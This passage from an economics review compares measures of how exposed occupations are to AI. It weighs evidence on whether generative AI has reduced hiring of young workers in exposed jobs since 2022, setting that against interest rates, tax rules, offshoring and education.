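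Two estimates from international organizations also cover Europe. The International Monetary Fund's *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga and colleagues, 2024) estimated that about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies were exposed. The International Labour Organization's *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) put the share in high-income countries at 34 percent. For the most recent US estimate, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi had seven AI models re-rate nearly 19,000 tasks for the systems of 2026.

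| Measure | What counts as exposed | Place | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | More than half of tasks | United States | 19 percent |
| Mouchel and colleagues, 2026 | Score above 0.5 | United States | 23 percent |
| International Monetary Fund, 2024 | Score above the median | Advanced economies | about 60 percent |
| International Labour Organization, 2025 | Any exposure to generative AI | High-income countries | 34 percent |
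| German task count, for 2024 | More than 70 percent of core tasks, any computer technology | Germany | about 36 percent |

These figures differ mainly in what they count, so they are not evidence that Europeans are more exposed than Americans.

### Programmers and motorcycle mechanics

Frey and Osborne scored motorcycle mechanics as more at risk than computer programmers, but programmers rank higher on Anthropic's coverage measure. The table compares the two measures for these and a few other occupations.

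| Occupation | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 0.99 | 67 percent |
| Motorcycle mechanics | 0.79 | 0 |
| Dishwashers | 0.77 | 0 |
| Bartenders | 0.77 | 0 |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | 75 percent |

The two columns measure different things, so only their rankings can be compared. Programmers went from well below motorcycle mechanics to first among all occupations, while data entry keyers stayed near the top. A zero means that Claude was rarely or never used for that occupation's tasks, and 30 percent of US workers are in such occupations.

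Microsoft's data show a similar reversal. Translators, writers and mathematicians are among the occupations where AI is most applicable, though Frey and Osborne scored writers and mathematicians below 0.05 in 2013. They scored roofers at 0.90, but roofers score 0.009 on Microsoft's measure, where the highest-scoring group, media and communication workers, averages 0.38.

Some of this reversal arises because the studies measured different technologies. Frey and Osborne considered all computer-controlled equipment, including robots and self-driving vehicles, whereas the newer measures cover only language models and the software around them. Mouchel and colleagues told their raters to assume that the AI had no physical sensors or moving parts. A roofer would get a low score on such a measure even if a good roofing robot were on sale. The new rankings are therefore decent evidence that office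 work is more exposed than it was, but hardly any that manual work is safer.

The relationship between risk and pay has also changed, though researchers dispute by how much. In Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate, risk fell steeply as wages and education rose. Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure tends to rise with wages, and in Anthropic's data the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47 percent more than those with no exposure. The Congressional Research Service notes that more education used to lead to work that technology could not replace, but that this is no longer certain. Tomlinson and colleagues, however, found only a weak correlation with wages (0.13), partly because many modestly paid sales and office workers also deal mostly in information.

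### Who rates the tasks

Frey and Osborne relied on a workshop of machine-learning researchers who may not have known much about accountancy. Eloundou and her three co-authors had a similar problem, since they rated many tasks themselves and left the rest to people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. Three of the four co-authors worked at OpenAI at the time. They acknowledge that the group of raters was not occupationally diverse.

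Using GPT-4 as a second rater gave only weak support to the human ratings of direct exposure (E1). The two sets of ratings agreed on 81 percent of tasks, but each applied the E1 label to only about 15 percent of tasks, so two raters assigning it at random at that rate would have agreed about 75 percent of the time. The correlation between the two sets was 0.22. It rose to 0.65 when E1 and E2 were combined, so the raters agreed much more on what AI might do with extra software than on what it could already do alone.

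The International Labour Organization's study improves on this by surveying 1,640 workers in Poland before experts reviewed the ratings. Measures of actual use don't require anyone to predict what AI can do, but they depend on who uses the product. For instance, Claude is popular with programmers, which raises programmers' scores. Anthropic's measure also depends on the 2023 ratings, because a task that Eloundou and colleagues rated E0 can never count as covered. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) concludes that such a hybrid score can't serve as independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI.

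### Assistance and replacement

If AI halves the time a report takes, an employer can halve the number of people writing reports or ask for twice as many reports. Eloundou and colleagues did not try to distinguish the two, so a high β could mean either.

Later measures try to distinguish between AI assisting with work and AI doing it. Anthropic gives assistance half weight, which is a reasonable start, though the choice of a half is arbitrary. Tomlinson and colleagues separate what the user was trying to do from what the AI did. Fast-food cooks rank higher than 83 percent of occupations when measured by the user's goal, but higher than only 6 percent when measured by the AI's actions, because AI can give cooks advice but can't prepare food. Even so, they warn against assuming that jobs in which AI performs more of the work will disappear, citing the history of bank tellers.

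The International Monetary Fund's study comes closest to testing the argument about trust. It assesses occupations for face-to-face contact, serious consequences of error and other features that make people reluctant to leave AI unsupervised. By this measure, roughly half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies are more likely to benefit from AI than to lose out. A judge and a telemarketer may both be highly exposed, but only the judge is in the half more likely to benefit. This result depends on the prediction that society will continue to insist on human judges.

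None of these measures addresses Frey and Osborne's old objection that firms can rearrange work to suit machines. They now add that electric lighting eliminated lamplighters even though nobody built a robot to climb lampposts.

### How far the measures agree and how fast they date

The new measures appear to agree fairly well. Microsoft's scores correlate at 0.73 with the 2023 ratings. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) reports rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.80 between its index and several other AI measures, but only 0.31 with an older one based on patents.

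Much of this agreement is about which work is physical. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scored nearly 18,000 tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The scores' correlation with the 2023 ratings was about 0.91, but only around 0.4 without physical tasks. So the measures reliably distinguish an analyst from a roofer but are much less reliable at telling office jobs apart.

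Mouchel and colleagues raised the score for paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86, one of the largest increases for any occupation. In Microsoft's data, however, legal support workers, the group that includes paralegals, score 0.06, the same as agricultural workers. A paralegal deciding whether to retrain would reach opposite conclusions from the two scores, which may differ because law firms use specialized software instead of Copilot.

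The total number of exposed workers is even less certain. Much of it depends on how much credit to give tasks that need additional software, for which the 2023 study chose a half. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the number of US workers with a score above 0.5 for other choices:

| Credit for tasks that need more software | 2023 ratings by GPT-4 | 2026 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
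| Half | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

The 2023 ratings put anywhere from 4 to 57 percent of workers above the line, depending on how much credit goes to software that may not exist yet. Frey and Osborne's 0.7 threshold has the same weakness. More data on AI can't remove it, because the right credit depends on whether the aim is to describe the present or to prepare for the future. The new ratings give a lower total than the old ones when only direct exposure counts, and a higher one when software that may not exist yet gets full credit.

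Ratings also go out of date quickly. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues found that occupations relying on science and critical thinking were less exposed, which looks doubtful after the proofs of 2026. Mouchel and colleagues point out that researchers still use those ratings to study employment. Their own update may be too cautious, since it used fairly small models to rate what much larger ones could do. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) compared ratings from older and newer models and found that they gave different levels of exposure and ranked roles somewhat differently.

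The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, partly avoid these problems by combining sources. TechInformed reports that the bureau used three theoretical measures and two based on use of Claude and Copilot, and sorted occupations into four levels from low to very high. The levels are relative, so they don't depend on any one estimate of the total. But if AI became much better at every kind of work at once, their ranking would hardly change.

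## Employment and unemployment since 2022

US unemployment was 3.6 percent in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By December 2025 it had risen to 4.4 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). It then fell, even as AI systems improved quickly. The Bureau reported 4.1 percent in October 2026 and 4.0 percent in November, although the November drop came from a shrinking labour force. Euro-area unemployment was a little over 6 percent in 2025, slightly lower than in late 2022, according to Eurostat.

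Neither economy has mass unemployment. Economists disagree about whether AI has made it harder for some people, mainly young people, to get into office work. Most studies that find an effect find it in hiring rather than dismissals, which makes it hard to distinguish from an ordinary slowdown.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports the best-known effect. It uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers. The main sample is a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups using the 2023 exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues.

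Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, at 89 jobs instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022. With data up to July 2025, the gap was 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap.

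Total employment at these firms rose by 6 percent, and by 4 percent even in the most exposed occupations. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so serious job losses among them barely change the total. Within this age group, growth in less exposed jobs offset over two thirds of the losses in more exposed ones, and overall employment fell by only 2 percent.

Data on how people use Claude suggest that AI's effect on employment depends on whether it does tasks for people or assists them. In occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, employment of young workers fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation of such use. Where people mostly use it for assistance, employment was flat or rising, especially among workers over 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge learned on the job, which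 would hurt newcomers most. Base pay hardly diverged between more and less exposed jobs, as one would expect if wages adjust slowly and employers cut hiring instead, though base pay excludes bonuses and shares.

The 19 percent figure probably overstates the nationwide change. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed group grew 13 points less than in the least exposed group in the ADP data, but only 2 points less in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and that gap is within the survey's margin of error. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. The main estimates in earlier versions of the study adjusted for shocks to individual firms. In the latest data, these estimates still point to a decline, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the precision of these estimates varies with the sample.

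### Fewer hires, not more dismissals

The ADP records show that firms hired fewer newcomers in exposed occupations. Young people in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often, and separation rates fell in both the most and the least exposed occupations.

Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations whose tasks AI can do, especially for young workers. People in these occupations take longer to find new jobs, but they are not leaving their jobs any faster.

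Earlier data had suggested the opposite. EIG (2025), a US think tank, calculated that unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points between 2022 and early 2025 among the most exposed fifth of workers, and by 0.94 points among the least exposed fifth. Kaymak's study appeared over a year later, and the effect may have become visible only in the interim. The two studies may also differ in which occupations they count as exposed.

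Many young people go straight from education into a job and never count as unemployed. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) attribute most of the decline in these workers' employment to fewer people entering jobs this way. The Dallas Fed, where they work, reports that the share of young entrants to the most exposed occupations who find work in their first month has dropped by more than three percentage points since November 2023, while the share for the least exposed occupations has held steady. Atkinson and Yamco infer only a slight effect on national unemployment so far.

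Hiring that never happens isn't recorded, so estimating its size requires an assumption about what employers would otherwise have done. Irwin and Brown (2026), writing for the news site Axios, describe one such estimate in *1m+ missing jobs*. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and the organization RAISE US projected white-collar employment from its 2005 to 2019 growth trend and compared the projection with the actual figure. On that trend, about 33.4 million people would have had white-collar jobs, but about 31.9 million did, a shortfall of 1.5 million.

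This estimate is uncertain because it depends on a trend line. The labour force has grown more slowly as baby boomers retire and immigration falls, so employment could have dropped below the old trend even if AI had no effect. The change since April 2023 can be measured without a trend line. White-collar employment fell by about 700,000 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The paper that gives the estimate also lists higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

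### The European Central Bank's study of US occupations

Moder and Pommer (2026), economists at the European Central Bank, studied the United States because they expected AI's effects to appear there first. *AI and the US labour market* divides occupations into three groups by the risk that AI will replace workers. Like the International Monetary Fund's study of exposure, it treats an exposed job as safer if AI complements the work.

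Between 2019 and 2025, employment fell by more than 4 percent in high-risk occupations, such as graphic designers, and rose by 13 percent in low-risk ones, such as electricians. The high-risk share of US employment fell from 35 to 33 percent. After accounting for changes in each industry, employment growth was still about 15 percentage points lower in high-risk occupations than in low-risk ones. Moder and Pommer found no significant effect on hourly wages.

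The study concludes that AI has already reallocated jobs, but its method can't establish this. The comparison begins three years before ChatGPT's release, runs through the pandemic, and includes no data on whether employers in these occupations used AI. Many office jobs had already been declining for decades because of older software. The gap widened faster after late 2022, which is consistent with an effect of generative AI, but other things also changed in 2022.

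Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic, using their own measure of exposure, found no significant rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations. Moder and Pommer suggest that this could be because people who would once have taken high-risk jobs have found different work.

### Exposed jobs before ChatGPT

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that these jobs began to worsen months before people started using generative AI. That timing would be evidence against generative AI as the cause. They first circulated the paper in January 2026 and revised it in October.

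Like Frank's 2023 study, it measures how likely workers in different occupations are to be on unemployment benefits, using 22 broad groups from January 2015 to October 2025. The risk for workers in exposed groups, such as computing, is typically 20 to 80 percent lower than for those in less exposed groups, such as construction. This gap grew during the pandemic, when office staff could work from home, and began to shrink in early 2022. In some quarters since 2023 it has disappeared. But the risk for the most exposed workers levelled off after ChatGPT's release, even as AI spread.

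Frank and colleagues then tested whether interest rates could explain the change. A variable for the period after ChatGPT's release, used on its own, seems to show that exposed workers' risk jumped. But it explains almost nothing once the model allows exposed occupations to respond differently to the Federal Reserve's interest rate.

This is a serious problem for any study that treats November 2022 as the moment AI arrived, but it is less persuasive as proof that interest rates were responsible. Rates were close to zero in 2020 and 2021, when people were unusually safe from unemployment if they could work from home, so the model's estimated effect of interest rates may include an effect of remote work. The job market was also exceptionally strong in early 2022, so some deterioration was likely.

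Benefit records also miss people who have never had a job, the group most affected in the payroll data. To cover them, Frank and colleagues examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and these gaps also opened before ChatGPT's release. Yet after the release, graduates found jobs faster if their courses had taught more of the skills that language models have, and these graduates earned more if they went into highly exposed occupations. One would expect the opposite if employers were replacing those skills, although subjects such as computing may have offered good prospects for other reasons.

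### Interest rates, pandemic hiring, tax rules and offshoring

#### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates hurt firms that spend now in the hope of later growth, including many technology companies. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (January 2026) concluded that the rate increases may have reduced entry-level jobs more than AI did, based on the Fed's regional reports, in which businesses described AI's effect on employment as limited.

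Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that interest rates affect employment in general but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. In their data, occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and accounting for this sensitivity hardly changes the result. But their measure uses episodes from before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that produce goods, so it may miss how rates affected software firms in 2022. The timing since then is better evidence, because rates peaked in 2023 and later came down, but the gap for young workers kept widening until at least June 2026.

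#### Hiring booms that reversed

Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Excluding computer occupations from the ADP data barely changes the gap for young workers, and excluding technology firms narrows it only slightly, so those cutbacks can't be the main cause.

Exposed occupations in general also had a boom, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate how much of the later fall reversed it. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020 and has since fallen by 30. The first 13 points of that fall returned it to its 2018–19 level around November 2022. The other 17 points came afterwards, and a simple reversal of the boom should not have produced them.

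#### Tax rules

From January 2022, US firms had to spread the deduction for software development costs over five years, or fifteen if the work was done abroad, instead of taking it all in the year they paid. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on programmers in the US made no profit, but it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year and owed 21 percent tax on the other $900,000.

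The timing of the tax rule fits the early-2022 deterioration very well, and the rule gave firms a reason to employ fewer programmers, but not fewer receptionists or bookkeeping clerks. Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States in July 2025, and the gap in the ADP data has since widened from 15 to 19 percent. Some firms may have been slow to respond, but the tax rule seems to be a partial explanation at most.

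#### Offshoring and remote work

If a job can be done from home, a firm can often move it to a cheaper country. Remote work may also discourage employers from hiring inexperienced staff, who are harder to train at a distance. Remote jobs tend to be exposed to AI too, so explanations based on offshoring, remote work and AI all predict roughly the same losses.

In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and found that the link between AI and early-career hiring is much weaker after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with the ADP data and still found a link. They also found slower growth for young workers in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller. Offshoring and remote work are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but two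 good data sets give different results on how much they matter.

#### Education

The share of workers in an occupation who have a degree changes the ADP result more than any other factor. The table shows how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group lagged behind growth in the least exposed group from November 2022 to June 2026.

| What the comparison holds constant | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
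|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points | 19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | 17.4 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points | 18.5 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points | 5.9 points |
| All three | 8.0 points | 5.1 points |

Controlling for education shrinks the gap by half or more, and most of what remains could be due to chance. This could mean that something other than AI hurt graduates, such as poor teaching during the pandemic. But if AI is good at what universities teach, comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates removes part of AI's effect. The two sets of estimates are far apart, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat them as a range, which seems right.

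### Graduates in the summer of 2026

New graduates should be among the first to suffer if employers use AI for junior work. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to examine new graduates' unemployment from June to August 2026. They thought 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show.

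Unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree rose in June 2026 and then began to fall, as it does every summer. It did not jump compared with the previous four summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either. They found some sign that unemployment was higher where remote work was more common.

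The study is useful because it counts people whom unemployment figures usually leave out. But three of the four earlier summers it uses for comparison came after ChatGPT's release, so it would understate a gradual deterioration since 2023. It also counts a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café as employed. Exposed occupations could therefore hire far fewer graduates without raising graduate unemployment, as long as those graduates found other jobs.

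Studies of the whole workforce tend to find even less. In its October 2026 update, the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and no clear change in the mix of occupations following AI's arrival, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). An earlier update called fears about AI's effect on jobs "largely speculative", according to Fortune (2026), which noted that Amazon had blamed bureaucracy, not AI, for more than 30,000 job cuts. Brookings also considers claims of harm to particular groups premature.

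These conclusions are compatible with harm to young workers in exposed occupations, who are such a small part of the workforce that their prospects could get much worse while nationwide figures looked stable.

### Denmark and the euro area

Most American studies infer AI's effect from the kind of work people do, without knowing whether those people use AI. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of AI chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on either, and the data were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than about 1 percent. Frank and colleagues report that a second wave of the survey also found no measurable effect on earnings, even though nearly everyone in workplaces that supported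 chatbots was using them.

This is strong evidence that using a chatbot did not reduce the average Danish user's income. It is weaker evidence about people whom firms never hired, because a survey of workers excludes people without jobs. It is also weaker evidence about AI agents that complete long tasks unaided than about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024.

The share of euro area workers who use AI also rose, from 26 percent in 2024 to 52 percent in 2026, and users reported saving a median of three hours a week, according to a European Central Bank survey in 11 countries described in Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). If these figures are roughly accurate, AI frees about 4 percent of all working time, enough in principle to do without one worker in 25. Unemployment hasn't risen to match. Workers may be producing more or working less hard, and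 it is hard to cut jobs when the time saved is spread across many workers.

Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026) reports on another of the bank's surveys, which covered about 5,000 European firms. Two thirds said their employees used AI, but only about a quarter invested in it directly. Moder and Pommer cite the finding that heavy users and investors were more likely than other firms to hire. They also cite a study of EU firms by Iñaki Aldasoro and co-authors, in which adopters became more productive without replacing workers in the short term. As with robots, firms that adopt AI may have been growing anyway, and they may take business from rivals, which then employ fewer people.

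### Call centres

Customer service jobs are among the most exposed to AI, and firms were moving them abroad long before chatbots could do the work. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that global call centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. The Philippines, one of the main destinations for this work, seems to contradict the trend. Its industry association says call centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times's *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026).

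Both can be true if chatbots reduce the total amount of work while firms move more of what remains to cheaper countries. In this invented example, they do both at once:

| | Call-centre jobs before | Jobs after |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | 100 | 85 |
| Philippines | 50 | 57 |
| Total | 150 | 142 |

The total falls by 5.3 percent. An analyst with data only from the rich countries would see 15 jobs disappear and might blame AI for all of them, although seven had moved to the Philippines. An analyst who saw only the growth in the Philippines would conclude that AI was harmless, although the country might have gained more jobs without it. Exposure scores can't separate automation from offshoring, because a job's score is the same whether a chatbot replaces the worker or the job moves abroad.

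The real figures don't show how much of the loss is due to automation and how much to offshoring. The Philippine figure is not strictly comparable with Revelio's, because it covers a single year and includes other office services, such as bookkeeping for foreign clients. Separating the two causes would require data on how many customer enquiries people still handle worldwide, and how many each person handles.

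Revelio also found that half of the workers in middle-income countries who leave their jobs take other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. This is a form of reabsorption, but much of the new work is also exposed to AI.

### Slow job finding in a slump and in a structural change

A firm may leave a vacancy unfilled because it is short of orders, because it has given a junior analyst's work to an AI model, or because it is waiting to see what AI can do next year. Axios noted that the Fed's reports in January 2026 included an IT services firm that had paused hiring while it considered using AI instead. In all three cases the job-finding rate falls without anyone losing a job, but only the firm that gave the analyst's work to an AI model has replaced labour with a machine.

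A general hiring slowdown can produce a pattern that looks specific to exposed jobs. Suppose an occupation that requires a degree hires everyone at 22 and has 25 workers of each age from 22 to 25. Each year 25 of them turn 26, so it has to hire 25 people to keep the age group at 100. If it hires only 20 a year, the group shrinks to 80 within four years. In an occupation that hires at 18, the same cut takes four years to reach the 22-year-olds, because workers hired before the cut are still reaching that age. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so a hiring slump unrelated to AI could produce a gap close to the 19 percent in the ADP data.

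Brynjolfsson and colleagues recognize this possibility. They found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where the slump should matter much less. The second sample is smaller and more volatile, but together the two checks make it unlikely that the slump explains the whole divergence.

In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, Richmond Fed economists Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) tried to measure the cyclical and structural parts of unemployment separately. They attribute almost the entire recent rise in US unemployment to people leaving unemployment more slowly. They also compare people who are almost always employed with people who have strong ties to the labour market but lose work more often. In past slumps and recoveries, the rates at which the two groups left unemployment moved together. Since 2023,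 the rate has fallen considerably more for the steadily employed, mainly for those in occupations exposed to AI. The only similar episode was in the early 2000s, when personal computers were spreading.

In *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) find that the monthly rate of exit from unemployment fell most for steadily employed people in exposed occupations. However, this group accounted for at most about a third of the national decline between July 2023 and March 2026, while people in less exposed occupations accounted for roughly half. A group's effect on the overall rate depends on its share of the unemployed as well as the size of its own decline. For example, a 10-point drop in a group that makes up 15 percent of the unemployed lowers the overall rate by 1.5 points, while a 5-point drop in a group that makes up 40 percent lowers it by 2 points.

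This is the most direct attempt to answer the question, and it suggests that AI does not explain most of the slowdown. AI could explain the smaller, structural part, but the study identifies AI's role with an index that Michael Webb built from patents in 2020, before generative AI, and patent-based measures agree only weakly with newer ones. The structural part could also reflect offshoring or the end of the pandemic boom, which would also hit steadily employed office workers. The larger part is common to all groups, but it still may not disappear when spending picks up.

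Other evidence is similarly mixed. The Dallas Fed compared the fall in job finding among young entrants to exposed occupations with past business cycles and concluded that it wasn't typical of them. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that the long-term unemployment rate has been stable since August 2025, which doesn't suggest a growing pool of people whom the economy can't use. But in most age and education groups, people out of work for six months or more make up a larger share of the unemployed than before the pandemic. Berger expects recessions and recoveries to remain the main influence on unemployment.

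A broad recovery in hiring would be more informative than any of these comparisons, because it would show whether hiring also recovers in exposed occupations. US employers added jobs in October 2026, including in professional and business services, which employ many exposed workers, but they cut jobs overall in November.
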